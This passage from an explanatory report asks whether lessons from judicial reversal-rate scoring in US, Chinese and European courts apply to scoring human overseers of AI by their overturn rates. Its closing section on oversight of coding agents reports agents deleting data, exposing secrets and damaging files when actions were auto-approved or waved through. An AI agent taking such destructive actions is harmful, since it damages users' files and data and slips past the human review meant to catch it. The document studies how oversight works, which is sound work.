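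Another approach is to see how lower courts respond when the higher court changes. *Strategic Defiance and Compliance in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Westerland, Segal and colleagues, 2010) examined 10,198 occasions on which federal appeals courts later dealt with a random sample of 500 Supreme Court cases. The appeals courts treated a precedent much more harshly when the current Supreme Court was ideologically distant from the one that had set it. After adjusting for that distance, the study found that the appeal judges' own politics made no difference. Westerland and colleagues see this as evidence that the Supreme Court has strong control over lower courts, even though it hears and reverses well under 1% of their cases.

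Loyalty to the original precedents can't explain this pattern, because the appeals courts were moving away from them. *Understanding Judicial Hierarchy* (2006) points out that the Supreme Court's legal doctrine shifts along with its membership. Lower-court judges who adjust may therefore be trying to avoid reversal, or they may just be following the law as it changes.

### Klein and Hume's test

The Supreme Court can reverse a decision only if it hears the case, so if fear of reversal makes appeals court judges conform, they should conform most in the cases the Court is most likely to hear. Judges who conform out of duty or conviction should do so just as often in cases the Court will probably never hear.

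Klein and Hume tested this on 450 federal appeals court cases about whether a police search was lawful, choosing 15 at random from each year from 1961 to 1990. They first predicted how the Supreme Court would have decided each case, using a statistical model that other researchers had built from the Court's rulings on searches. The model estimates the chance that the Court would uphold a search, based on facts such as where the police searched, how extensively, and whether they had a warrant. It also allows for the Court's growing conservatism. Klein and Hume predicted that the Court would uphold a search if the chance was above 50%.

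The appeals courts' decisions matched the prediction in 354 of the 450 cases (78.7%). An earlier version of the model accounted for only about three-quarters of the Supreme Court's own decisions, so some of the mismatches are probably errors in the prediction rather than defiance by the judges.

Klein and Hume then estimated how likely the Supreme Court was to hear each case if the appeals court went against the predicted decision. They used only features that appeal judges could have been aware of before they ruled. Four of these affected the chance of review:

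- whether the trial judge had published an opinion, which suggests that the case was important;
- whether the appeals court's judges had heard the case *en banc*, meaning all or most of them together;
- whether an opinion in the case mentioned a disagreement between circuits;
- how many cases the appeals courts were deciding at the time, since they all compete for the Supreme Court's attention.

Grouping the cases by their estimated chance of review gives the following results:

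| Chance of review if the appeals court defied the Supreme Court | Cases | Matched the predicted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 217 | 177 (82%) |
| 20% to 50% | 157 | 126 (80%) |
| Over 50% | 76 | 51 (67%) |

The appeals courts matched the Supreme Court least often when review was most likely. They matched it in 50 of the 52 cases with a 10% or lower chance of review, but in only 5 of the 9 cases with a chance above 80%. After Klein and Hume adjusted for the judges' ideology and for how predictable the Supreme Court's decision was, raising the chance of review from 10% to 50% made a match about 6 percentage points less likely. Fear of reversal should have made a match more likely.

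Judges who wanted to avoid review did have a reason to conform, because defying the predicted decision multiplied the odds of review by about nine. A case with the sample's average 27% chance of review after a defiant ruling would have had only about a 4% chance after a compliant one.

One objection is that en banc cases and disagreements between circuits often involve unsettled law. Judges may find it harder to predict the Supreme Court's decision in these cases, or may care more about reaching the outcome they prefer, and either could hide the effect of fear of reversal. Klein and Hume reply that they adjusted for predictability, and that judges also have more to lose in these cases because a reversal can set an unwelcome precedent for the whole country.

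Klein and Hume also point to a change that doesn't depend on the type of case. The appeals courts decided 2,681 cases in 1961 and 19,322 in 1990, so the risk of review in any one case fell sharply. Yet they estimate that judges in 1990 were only about 2% less likely to match the Supreme Court. In principle this answers the objection well, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true decline in matching could have been 10 points or more.

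One result does suggest that judges fear reversal. Appeals courts that the Supreme Court had recently reversed unusually often were more likely to decide cases the way it was predicted to. The difference between courts at the 20th and 80th percentiles of recent reversals was about 4 points. Klein and Hume call this fairly weak evidence.

They conclude that fear of reversal can't explain most of the compliance they observed, but they don't conclude that it has no effect. They compare it to crime, where more police in a neighbourhood may reduce drug dealing. That would show that fear of punishment matters, but not that it is the reason most people don't deal drugs. They suspect that judges mostly comply because they want to reach legally sound decisions or because following past rulings saves time, though they call this speculation.

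The distinction matters for the bank. Suppose Eva would agree with the reviewers on 90% of writes if nobody scored her and 95% if somebody did. Fear of reversal would explain very little of her agreement, but it would change one decision in twenty, and those might be the decisions where an independent opinion was most useful.

### Evidence that the threat matters

Klein and Hume thought that trial judges might take the threat of reversal more seriously than appeal judges, because higher courts review trial judges' decisions more often. In *Appellate Court Influence over District Courts in the United States*, Olson and Rivero (2022) found signs of this. When the ideological balance of an appeals court changed, the trial judges below it changed their decisions in politicised cases accordingly. They responded more strongly where appeals courts reviewed and reversed more decisions.

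Olson and Rivero ran a test close to Klein and Hume's, but on trial judges, and got the opposite result. But an appeals court that reviews more decisions also gives trial judges more guidance about what it wants, so they may follow its preferences more closely because they know them better. Olson and Rivero found no evidence that the judges were seeking promotion or trying to reduce their workload.

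Randazzo (2008), in *Strategic Anticipation and the Hierarchy of Justice in U.S. District Courts*, studied trial court decisions from 1925 to 1996 that appeals courts later reviewed. When trial judges expected an unfavourable response on appeal, their ideology had about half as much influence on their rulings. This held for civil liberties and economic cases, but not for criminal ones.

The effect appeared only with a statistical model in which trial judges anticipate what the appeals court will do, not with conventional methods. Conventional methods may have missed it because they ignore anticipation, as Randazzo argues, but the finding still depends on how well the model describes the way judges decide. Nobody observed the judges' expectations directly. The sample also leaves out every ruling that the losing side did not appeal, and if judges were successfully avoiding appeals, it would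 be missing many of the rulings they had adjusted.

Appeal judges may also respond to the threat of reversal in some kinds of dispute. Smith (2014), in *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, examined their rulings on challenges to government agencies, using software to measure how much each opinion depended on the facts and how much on the meaning of the law. Higher courts are less likely to review disputes about facts, so judges who fear review should follow their own politics more freely in those disputes. Smith found that they did. In cases almost entirely about law, liberal and conservative judges ruled very similarly.

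Smith considers the likelihood of review the most plausible explanation. But legal rules may also leave judges less discretion than facts do. Two judges with different politics might read a clear statute the same way even if no court could reverse them, but disagree about whether an agency had enough evidence. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to vary the chance of review while keeping the type of dispute the same, as Klein and Hume tried to do.

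Judges may protect themselves through what they write as well as how they rule. In *Strategic Anticipation of En Banc Review in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Hinkle studied published search-and-seizure cases from 1953 to 2010, the same area of law as Klein and Hume. But here the threat came from the judges' own colleagues, who can rehear a panel's case en banc. Panels were less likely to limit the scope of a precedent if the full court's views were closer to that precedent.

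Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012), in *What Do Federal District Judges Want?*, found similar caution among trial judges. The judges published fewer but better opinions where the appeals court was politically mixed, which made it hard to predict which panel would review them. Choi and colleagues interpret this as an effort to have more decisions affirmed. If so, uncertainty about the reviewer encouraged careful work, although the judges also published less of their reasoning.

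### What judges do after a reversal

Comparing judges before and after a reversal is difficult because judges who are reversed may differ from those who aren't. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, addressed this problem with data from Norway, where courts randomly assign criminal cases to both trial judges and appeal panels. Some panels reverse more often than others, so two similar judges can pass similar sentences and only one be reversed, purely because different panels heard the appeals.

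After a reversal, judges shifted their later sentences in the same direction. For instance, when a panel replaced a prison sentence with a milder one, the judge became less likely to send other defendants to prison. The shift was larger for judges with less settled views, and after reversals that revealed more about what the appeals court wanted. We would expect both patterns if judges were learning.

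But the judges also overreacted, changing their sentencing more than the information in a single reversal justified under *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. They may have overestimated how much one case could teach them, or they may have wanted to avoid another reversal. If a reviewer overturned one of Eva's approvals, she might likewise block every similar write for a month. Even if the reviewer was right about that write, the reversal could make her worse at judging the others.

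In the United States, by contrast, Chen and Frankenreiter (2022) found in *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* that trial courts became 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the same way as an appeals court after it ruled on a related question. They studied trial court cases that were already under way at the time of the appeals ruling, and used the random assignment of appeal judges to isolate the ruling's effect. The effect appeared when the two cases belonged to the same area of law and the appeals court had decided the substance of its case, but reversals had no significant effect.

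Chen and Frankenreiter conclude that judges are motivated partly by a duty to follow the law. Judges' response to new rulings depended on what the appeals court had decided and not on whether it had reversed anyone, which is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the fact that the response was large. A large response could also come from wanting to avoid reversal, since following the latest ruling is the surest way to do that.

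The reviewer's explanation also matters when a case comes back. *The Hierarchical Influence of Courts of Appeals on District Courts* (Boyd, 2015) studied cases that appeals courts had reversed and sent back to 29 federal trial courts. Whether the final outcome changed depended heavily on the content and context of the appeals court's opinion. If a bank told Eva only that a reviewer had overturned her decision, she would have a reason to fear the next review but little idea of what to do differently.

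### Do reversals harm judges' careers?

Judges would have a stronger reason to fear reversals if reversals made them less likely to be promoted. Researchers sometimes cite Salzberger and Fenn's *Judicial Independence* (1999) as evidence that this happens. The study concerns promotions from the English Court of Appeal to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The Lord Chancellor, a cabinet member, had a key role in choosing whom to promote.

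According to *Understanding Judicial Hierarchy*, Salzberger and Fenn found that pro-government judges who reversed fewer lower-court decisions were promoted faster. This finding is about how often the judges reversed others, not how often the House of Lords reversed them. It suggests that judges could gain by reviewing leniently. That would give the bank reason to worry about the senior reviewers' incentives as well as Eva's.

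Choi, Gulati and Posner (2015), in *The Role of Competence in Promotions from the Lower Federal Courts*, found that US presidents take little account of competence when they promote trial judges to the appeals courts. A related working paper, *A Winner's Curse?*, found that presidents promoted neither the judges who scored lowest on measures of competence nor those who scored highest.

Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, found that judges who were reversed more often were less likely to be promoted. They followed 2,588 federal trial judges from 1930 onwards, of whom 232 were promoted. A judge whose reversal rate was one standard deviation higher had about 15% lower odds of promotion in a given year. When they looked only at 2001 to 2012, the period Choi and colleagues had studied, they also found no significant effect. They attributed the difference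 mainly to the larger number of promotions in their full sample.

The penalty is small in absolute terms. Trial judges had on average a 0.64% chance of promotion each year, and 15% lower odds would reduce that to about 0.55%. Having a sitting president from the same party as the president who appointed the judge raised the odds roughly eightfold. A judge who wanted promotion would gain much more from a favourable election than from never being reversed.

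Davidson and colleagues also tested whether bad luck on appeal hurts judges' chances of promotion. Appeal panels are assigned at random, so some trial judges face harsher panels than others and are reversed more often for the same quality of work. The researchers found no sign that presidents held this against them, but this part of the study included only 116 promotions, too few to rule it out.

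### Judges who keep their jobs regardless

US federal judges hold office for life and are extremely rarely removed. A reversal can embarrass them or slightly reduce their chance of promotion, but it doesn't threaten their job or salary. If some of them still adjust their decisions to avoid reversals, people with less job security would probably do so more.

Suppose the bank reviews 50 of Eva's decisions a year and won't renew her contract if reviewers overturn more than 10% of them. They have already overturned five this year, so she will lose her job if they overturn one more. She has good reason to decide the next doubtful write as the reviewers would, even if she is almost certain they are wrong.

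Judges also have reasons that Eva may lack for agreeing with higher courts. Years of legal training have taught them that following precedent is part of deciding correctly, so fear of reversal explains less of their agreement. But courts publish reversals with reasons, often in cases where the trial judge's name is well known, whereas perhaps only Eva and her manager see hers. Some judges may therefore mind a reversal more than an overseer would, even though they have less to lose financially.

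Job security also lets judges who often disagree with the appeals court stay on the bench. If the bank dismissed the overseers with the highest overturn rates each year, it would gradually be left with people who see applications the way its reviewers do. Overseers and reviewers would agree more and more often, even if every overseer decided honestly.

The bank could test for fear of reversal more directly than researchers can in the courts, because it controls the chance of review. It could tell overseers that reviewers will check half of the writes involving second jobs this month and almost none next month, and do the reverse for some other kind of write. If overseers agreed with reviewers more when review was likely, they might only be working harder. Fear would be the likelier explanation if they had said beforehand that they thought the manual was wrong about second jobs, but followed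 it mainly in the months when someone was checking.

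## What happened when courts and agencies made reversal rates a performance target?

US federal trial and appeal judges have lifetime jobs and no reversal targets. Chinese judges and US immigration judges have worked under formal schemes in which they could lose points, money or a good appraisal if their decisions were reversed or remanded. US Social Security judges have faced extra scrutiny if they awarded benefits unusually often. The last three groups also had quotas, deadlines or other goals, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of counting reversals. But some of these judges clearly found ways to avoid reversals without deciding cases any better.

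### Reversals in Chinese judges' scores

A party who loses in a Chinese local court can appeal once, usually to the city's intermediate court. That court can change the judgment or send the case back for retrial, and Chinese courts usually count both outcomes together. Carl Minzner's *Judicial Disciplinary Systems for Incorrectly Decided Cases* (2009) traces the punishment of judges for wrong decisions back to imperial times. By the 2000s, local courts were including changed and returned cases in their annual performance targets.

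The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, then created a national scheme, which it piloted in 2008 and formally introduced in 2011. Its 31 indicators were grouped under fairness, efficiency and impact. According to China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal* (2019), the fairness indicators mainly measured how many of a judge's cases other judges overturned. The most influential one for trial judges was the share of their cases changed or sent back on appeal, which had a weight of 19%. A similar indicator, for judgments corrected after they had become final, had a weight of 21%. These were the two largest weights in the scheme.

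In *The Judicial Cadre Evaluation System in China* (2015), Kinkel and Hurst reported that each judge had a personal score and could lose points when a higher court sent a case back. One local court in Shenzhen had to keep its reversals and remands to 12% or less. In some cities, the year-end bonus tied to these scores could equal a judge's basic salary. Judges who did much worse than their colleagues on an important indicator might lose the bonus or be fined, and in serious cases they faced transfer or demotion.

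The national scheme had no pass mark, and some provinces ranked their courts against one another, so a court could do badly even with very few reversals. Between October 2010 and the end of 2011, higher courts reversed or sent back 102 cases from one busy court in a rich coastal city. Its reversal rate of 0.65% was the worst in the city. This figure may not be comparable with Shenzhen's 12% limit. The coastal court probably divided by all the cases it had decided, since 102 is 0.65% of about 15,700, while Shenzhen's limit may have applied only to appealed cases.

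The coastal court's leaders reviewed every reversal. Of 16 cases reversed or sent back in early 2012, they rated their own judge's work satisfactory in eight, "basically satisfactory" in six and unsatisfactory in two. An internal newsletter claimed that the intermediate court had sent back one traffic case only because the defendant's sister was writing letters to everyone and it wanted to stay out of trouble.

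The leaders had an obvious interest in blaming the reviewers, but the reviewers also had an incentive to overturn judgments. The intermediate court scored better on some of its indicators when it reopened and corrected lower courts' final judgments, and those corrections counted against the lower courts. A bank would create the same conflict of interest if it paid its senior reviewers for each decision they overturned and cut the overseer's pay each time.

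Judges could also avoid giving a judgment that anyone could appeal. Some stalled when they expected an appeal whichever way they ruled. Others pressed the parties to settle through court mediation, which leaves no judgment to appeal. China Justice Observer reports that in rare cases judges used coercion or inducements to get a settlement or persuade a plaintiff to withdraw. The scheme also rewarded mediation directly, so fear of reversal was probably only part of the reason judges pushed for settlements. But these are still examples of chilling, because judges were avoiding decisions they were supposed to make.

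### Asking the higher court first

Chinese judges who don't know how the appeal court would rule on a difficult case can ask it, a practice called *qingshi*, or asking for instructions. They often ask informally, and they follow the advice they get. The practice goes back decades, and Minzner argues that penalties for reversals give judges a strong reason to use it. If the loser appeals, the case goes to the court that gave the advice.

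The losing party may not know that the trial judge asked the higher court for advice before ruling. The higher court may also have formed its view from the judge's summary, without hearing either side. If the advice was wrong, an appeal is unlikely to correct it, because the higher court would have to reject its own answer. The judge's reversal rate will fall whether or not the advice was good.

Suppose Eva phones the senior reviewer about every write that involves a second job and does what the reviewer says. Her overturn rate on those writes will be close to zero. If the reviewer is following the mistaken manual, the bank's records will show two people agreeing on each wrong decision, although only the reviewer made it.

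Asking for advice can still be sensible. A new judge who asks may get the law right the first time and save the parties an appeal, and Eva's job includes escalating cases she can't settle. The harm comes from treating the later review as independent when the reviewer has already given the answer. The bank could avoid this by recording each request for advice and sending the file to a different reviewer.

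China's Supreme People's Court has introduced formal procedures for judges to request advice from higher courts before ruling, but informal requests continue. In one contract dispute, a suburban court judge ruled that the defendant did not have to reimburse the plaintiff for a 2 million yuan penalty the plaintiff had paid to someone else. The intermediate court reversed the decision, saying he had misunderstood the legal nature of the payment. When his own court considered whether to penalise him, he said he had obtained the high court's approval and consulted an intermediate court before ruling. His court attributed the reversal to a difference of interpretation and deducted no points.

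Asking had not prevented the reversal, but it may have protected him from the penalty. By contrast, the same court recorded a "major flaw" for another judge who got one character wrong in a plaintiff's name.

### The end of the rankings and the return of the indicators

The national score rose almost every year until 2014, but some of the improvement came from manipulation. For example, courts refused new cases near the end of the year to protect their completion rates. In December 2014, the Supreme People's Court abolished the rankings and told courts to stop refusing cases. It kept the targets for legally required time limits but reduced the others to reference data, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court overhauls judicial performance indicators*.

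Judges later said that little had changed in practice. Under reforms that made them responsible for their decisions for life, many courts also began to review reversed cases systematically. The suburban court adopted its current procedure in late 2020. The intermediate court first says whether it thinks the trial judge made a mistake. Senior judges at the trial court then make the final decision and set the penalty:

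| Finding | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| No mistake | 0 |
| Minor flaw | 0.1 |
| Major flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Minor error | 2 |
| Major error | More than 2 |

In many urban courts, a judge earns one point for every 100 cases closed without a reversal or remand. A judge who makes a minor error loses two points, the credit for 200 such cases.

This is fairer than a plain reversal rate, because a judge can be overturned without losing points. In one case, a judge awarded a builder about 1 million yuan. The appeal court halved the sum because the customers had supposedly spent 500,000 yuan on repairs, although they had produced no invoices and the court didn't explain the figure. The trial court decided that its judge had made no error.

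But the procedure also made judges more dependent on their own superiors. The suburban court's leaders accepted ten of the eleven mistakes that the intermediate court identified in 2020, but only about 60% of the 29 it identified in 2021. Judges there and elsewhere found the distinctions between errors, flaws and differences of opinion subjective, and many thought superiors were more lenient with enthusiastic team players. A judge who feared a penalty therefore had reason to please the trial court's leaders as well as the judges who heard appeals.

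China's Supreme People's Court reintroduced national indicators on a trial basis in 2023 and formally in 2024. *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (Fan, 2024), a study of how Chinese courts manage their judges, describes how one local court turned a national indicator into targets for individual judges. The indicator measures how many separate proceedings each dispute generates, and the court's goal for 2023 was 1.42. To reach it, the court set each judge annual targets for how often parties accepted the first judgment, petitioned for a retrial, and complied voluntarily. Judges who missed these targets lost points in their appraisals and could not win commendations.

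An appeal-rate target penalises a judge for appeals even if they all fail. Many judges object that a party's dissatisfaction doesn't prove a judgment is wrong, according to China Justice Observer. The target also gives judges a reason to favour whichever side is more likely to appeal.

The money at stake may now be small in some courts. The head of one court's management office told Fan that the best and worst judges' pay differed by only about 1,000 yuan a year, almost no incentive, and that judges often took turns receiving honours. Judges may still care about their record for other reasons, such as promotion. Fan warns that detailed scoring can lead judges to pursue good figures instead of deciding each case on its merits.

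Fan also writes that panels may refer some cases to their court's adjudication committee even when the rules don't require it. The committee is a group of senior judges whose view is binding, and Fan treats these optional referrals as one way judges respond strategically to supervision. Cases that might set a new standard often have to go to court leaders anyway, which leaves individual judges little room to develop the law.

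By July 2024, 23 of the 26 indicators had improved over the previous year, according to the Supreme People's Court's *SPC holds consultation meeting on judicial adjudication data analysis for H1* (2024). The court's president, Zhang Jun, nevertheless warned against burdening frontline judges unnecessarily and called for checks on inaccurate data and rushed cases. After the indicators had been in official use for nine months, the court cut them to 18. Susan Finder, who writes the Supreme People's Court Monitor, infers that lower-court judges had reacted very badly. She thinks a more representative survey of their views beforehand could have avoided the policy reversal.

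Reversal measures are still in use after these changes. The Supreme People's Court's *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025) reports that rates of appeals, petitions, reversals and remands had all fallen, and presents this as proof that trial courts were judging better. Better judging could explain the declines, but so could more judges asking for instructions first, more parties giving up, or appeal courts becoming more reluctant to find fault. The national totals can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

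### The 15% target for US immigration judges

US immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone. They work for the Justice Department, which can appraise their work. Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, also part of the department, and a person who loses there can usually take the case to a federal appeals court.

In 2018 the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review set numerical targets for each judge, which took effect that October. To earn a satisfactory rating, a judge had to complete 700 cases a year and keep their remand rate below 15%. A rate above 20% was unsatisfactory. Judges also had to meet deadlines, such as finishing 95% of full hearings on the first scheduled date. The judges' union objected that the targets set judges' interest in keeping their jobs against their duty to hold fair hearings.

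In *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of decisions from before and after the change. Judges issued more removal orders under the new policy, both on the merits and *in absentia* (against people who had not come to court). The increase was greatest among judges previously least inclined to order removal. Blasingame and colleagues argue that the policy worked where earlier presidents' attempts to influence these judges had failed, because it credibly threatened the judges' jobs and chances of promotion.

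This is good evidence that the package of targets changed decisions. It doesn't isolate the effect of the remand target, because the 700-case quota and the deadlines began at the same time. The quota alone could explain the increase, since a judge can issue an in absentia order in minutes, while granting asylum usually requires a full hearing. Other immigration policies were also changing, which makes comparisons of decisions before and after October 2018 harder to interpret.

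Even the direction of the remand target's effect is unclear. Someone who receives an in absentia order can't appeal directly to the Board and must first ask the judge to reopen the case, so such orders carry less risk of a remand. The government always has a lawyer, while many of the people it wants to deport do not. Hübert's model, in which judges who fear reversal favour the side that would fight harder, would therefore predict more removal orders.

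But the government can't appeal a loss at the Board to a federal appeals court. Remands from those courts therefore come from appeals by people facing deportation, so a judge who feared remands would have a reason to take more care before ordering removal. Researchers could try to separate the effects of the remand target and the quota by comparing judges whose remand rates were already near 15% with judges who had much lower rates but similar trouble meeting the quota.

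The office dropped the targets in October 2021 and said it would develop new ones, but in 2025 it decided not to restore individual measures. Judges may still have felt insecure, because the Justice Department dismissed dozens of them that year, often without giving a reason.

### Social Security judges who awarded benefits too often

When a state agency refuses someone disability benefits, the claimant can ask for a hearing before one of the Social Security Administration's (SSA) administrative law judges. A claimant who loses again can go to the SSA's Appeals Council and then to a federal court. Claimants who win have no reason to appeal, so without some other form of review, a judge could wrongly award benefits and nobody would notice.

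In 1980 Congress required the agency to review some of the judges' decisions on its own initiative, under a programme named after the requirement's sponsor, Senator Henry Bellmon. To prepare, the agency had other officials reconsider about 3,600 cases. The judges had awarded benefits in 64% of them. The Appeals Council would have done so in 48%, and staff applying the state agencies' standards in 13%. A judge's apparent error rate would therefore have depended heavily on who reviewed the decisions.

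The agency began the reviews in 1981, concentrating on judges who awarded benefits unusually often. An award overrides the state agency's refusal, so this was like choosing overseers of AI for extra review based on how often they override it. Later, the agency gave more weight to how often the Appeals Council had changed a judge's awards, which is closer to an overturn rate. Judges under review could expect feedback and counselling, and possibly further action if they didn't improve.

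The agency had a reasonable argument for checking awards, since claimants already challenged refusals. But judges could avoid these checks by refusing more people, including some who were entitled to benefits.

The judges' association sued. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal trial court found that the agency was so preoccupied with award rates that judges could reasonably feel pressure to award benefits less often. The court criticised the agency's talk of "targeting", "goals" and "behavior modification". It concluded that the programme had violated at least the spirit of the Administrative Procedure Act, which protects these judges' independence. It ordered no remedy, because the agency had already stopped singling out individual judges. The ruling did not establish how many decisions the pressure had changed.

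The agency did better in *Nash v. Bowen* (1989). Simon Nash, an administrative law judge in Buffalo, had challenged its peer reviews, monthly production goals and use of "reversal rates", which here meant how often judges reversed state agencies' refusals, not how often their own decisions were reversed. The federal appeal court held that the agency could review the quality of judges' work and set reasonable production goals. It said coercing judges to lower their reversal rates would clearly infringe their independence, but upheld the trial court's finding that the agency had not done so.

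Both courts therefore objected to pressure on judges to refuse more claims, but they did not forbid the agency from collecting figures or looking for mistakes. The agency's rules now bar the Appeals Council from selecting cases for this kind of review based on which judge or office decided them.

### The agree rate

The agency later developed the *agree rate*, a measure much closer to the overturn rate. It is the share of a judge's reviewed decisions in which the Appeals Council finds no mistake serious enough to justify a reversal or remand. If the Council considers 200 requests to review a judge's decisions and finds such mistakes in 30, the agree rate is 170/200, or 85%.

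Claimants make these requests, so the measure omits refusals they didn't challenge and generally omits awards that gave them everything they wanted. A judge who awarded benefits to everyone would leave the Council almost nothing to review, and a judge who wrongly refused people could still have a high agree rate if those people gave up.

To check some of the missing cases, the agency began reviewing a random sample of awards before paying them. In the 2011 financial year, it reviewed 3,692 favourable decisions and took action on about 22%. Some of those claimants may still have deserved their awards, because the Council could send a case back if the judge had not explained the decision properly or had overlooked evidence.

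The agree rate also leaves out the outcomes of claimants' appeals to federal court. Gelbach and Marcus's 2016 study of Social Security disability litigation found that federal courts sent back about 45% of the cases they decided, with large differences between districts. The Council had usually let these decisions stand, so they had counted in the judges' favour. Claimants don't take a random sample of cases to court, so the 45% can't be read as the Council's overall error rate. But as at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, approval inside the agency was a poor guide to what a court would decide.

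The agency's best argument for collecting this information is that it helps judges learn. Ray and Lubbers (2015), in *A Government Success Story*, describe how the Appeals Council began recording its reasons for remands in a standard form so that staff could count and compare them. Judges had previously received little systematic feedback. An online tool now let them see why the Council had sent back their cases, compare their results with local and national averages, and find training on what they were getting wrong.

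Suppose the Council sends back 30 of a judge's cases, 20 of them because the judge didn't explain why a doctor's opinion carried little weight. The judge can work on that even if the agree rate is a poor measure of overall ability. If hundreds of judges have the same problem, the agency can offer a course or clarify an ambiguous rule. Federal law has long exempted administrative law judges from ordinary performance appraisals, which makes it easier to use the data for training without making the agree rate a formal grade.

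Training judges to satisfy the Appeals Council improves their decisions only to the extent that the Council is right. If the Council asks for longer explanations that the courts don't care about, judges will spend more time on each case for little benefit. If the Council overlooks something that courts consider essential, judges can raise their agree rates while still making the mistake. The agency can reduce this risk by also giving judges the federal courts' reasons for their rulings.

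### Why European standards reject reversal rates

In *Opinion No. 17* (2014), the Consultative Council of European Judges, a group of serving judges who advise the Council of Europe, calls it "problematic" to evaluate judges by the number or percentage of their decisions that are reversed. It makes an exception only when the number and nature of the reversals clearly show that a judge lacks the necessary knowledge of law and procedure.

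The Opinion's main reason is that appeal courts should decide whether individual rulings are correct, while evaluators should look at how a judge works. Evaluators can consider the judge's legal knowledge, diligence, efficiency and ability to communicate without deciding every case again. A judge might analyse the evidence carefully, explain an unsettled point of law clearly and still be overturned on appeal. Counting that reversal against the judge would penalise the kind of disagreement that appeals exist to resolve.

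The other reason is judicial independence, which European standards protect against pressure from other judges as well as from governments. A 2010 recommendation by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers says that higher courts should not tell judges how to decide individual cases, except through preliminary rulings or appeals. Informal qingshi would break this rule. The recommendation also says that judges should not be personally accountable when a higher court overrules or modifies their decisions. If a reversal damages a judge's career, the judge has a reason to guess what the higher court wants, even without instructions.

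The *Kyiv Recommendations* (2010) of ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, are stricter. They reject any evaluation of judges by the content of their decisions, including through reversal rates. In an April 2026 opinion, ODIHR again rejected reversal rates, but with a possible exception for manifest legal error.

A manifest error is one that a competent judge could not reasonably defend, such as applying a repealed law or imposing a sentence above the legal maximum. Penalising these errors is less likely to discourage independent judgement, because judges can avoid them without guessing what the higher court thinks. For Eva, approving an income of 4,200 when every payslip shows 2,400 might count as a manifest error, but counting income from a second job would not if she had explained why she thought the manual was wrong.

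To use this exception, someone has to read each reversal and judge how bad the mistake was. The suburban Chinese court tried something similar, and in 2021 its leaders rejected about 40% of the mistakes the intermediate court identified. If two courts can disagree that often about whether a judge made a mistake at all, evaluators should call an error manifest only when it is very obvious. Such errors would then probably be too rare to calculate a meaningful rate for each judge, so evaluators would have to consider them one by one.

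## How far do the findings about judges apply to human overseers of AI?

Researchers who study people overseeing AI systems have mostly asked what those people approve, how closely they look and which mistakes they catch, not how often later reviewers overturn their decisions. The arguments for and against using the overturn rate as a score therefore rest mainly on comparison with judges and other officials. The comparison is imperfect because an overseer may decide in seconds, give no reasons and never hear from the people affected. Some of these differences worsen the problems seen in courts, while others make the score more useful than it is for judges.

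### Seconds for each decision

Content moderators fall somewhere between judges and the bank's overseers. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes a study by Tania Chatterjee of moderators in India, who check posts that users or an algorithm have flagged. They typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 15 to 20 seconds, and they had to be accurate as well as fast. When people can reasonably disagree about a post, a platform can measure accuracy only by comparing the moderator's decision with someone else's, so an accuracy target works much like a limit on overturns.

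Such volumes remove one obstacle to scoring judges, the small number of reviews per person. If an auditor rechecked 1% of a moderator's decisions, that would be 15 per shift. After 29 shifts, the platform would have 435 reviews per person, enough to tell an overturn rate of 5% from one of 10%. The Board of Veterans' Appeals would need more than 15 years to get that many reviews per judge. Snap decisions probably also involve more plain slips and fewer of the reasonable disagreements about law that Judge Newman saw behind most reversals. If so, an overturn would be better evidence of a mistake.

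A moderator's mistake may be weak evidence of poor judgement. Chatterjee watched moderators' screens and saw them choose whatever they could assess fastest. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. If an auditor overturned the removal, the moderator's score would fall because of a quota and a badly designed menu. US immigration judges faced a similar conflict between deciding quickly and avoiding remands, but had far more time for each case.

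The moderators were also poorly paid and unlikely to complain because jobs were scarce, so they had more reason than federal judges to avoid being overturned. With 15 of their decisions audited each day, they would soon learn what an auditor wants. The findings about judges probably understate the problem in this respect.

### Decisions that leave no record

A later reviewer can re-examine only what someone has recorded. Judges usually leave a written decision, often with reasons. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, about how they oversee agents that write software. They describe four kinds of work, which would leave very different traces:

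| When | What the developer does | What a later reviewer could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Sets limits and standing instructions | The settings and instruction files |
| Planning | Works out a plan with the agent | The plan and the conversation, if someone saved them |
| During the task | Watches the agent and may stop it | Only the interventions |
| Afterwards | Reads the code and runs tests | The code, any comments and the final approval |

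The developers rarely watched agents at work, perhaps because they mostly gave the agents small tasks. If a developer doesn't intervene, we can't tell from the record whether they watched and saw nothing wrong or didn't watch.

Checking only the finished code would miss decisions to approve an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code, so a later reviewer who read only the code would uphold these approvals. The sample was not representative and the developers reported their own habits, so the true share could be quite different.

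Many agent actions involve no human decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, some products automatically allow whatever an agent does inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask the user only about actions that affect anything outside it. Users can also turn these questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval.

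The decision that mattered in those cases was to stop checking, which an overturn rate based on answers to individual requests would leave out. Settings also affect comparisons between people. An overseer who allows routine actions automatically and answers only the difficult requests could have a higher overturn rate than one who clicks through hundreds of harmless requests, even if the first is more careful.

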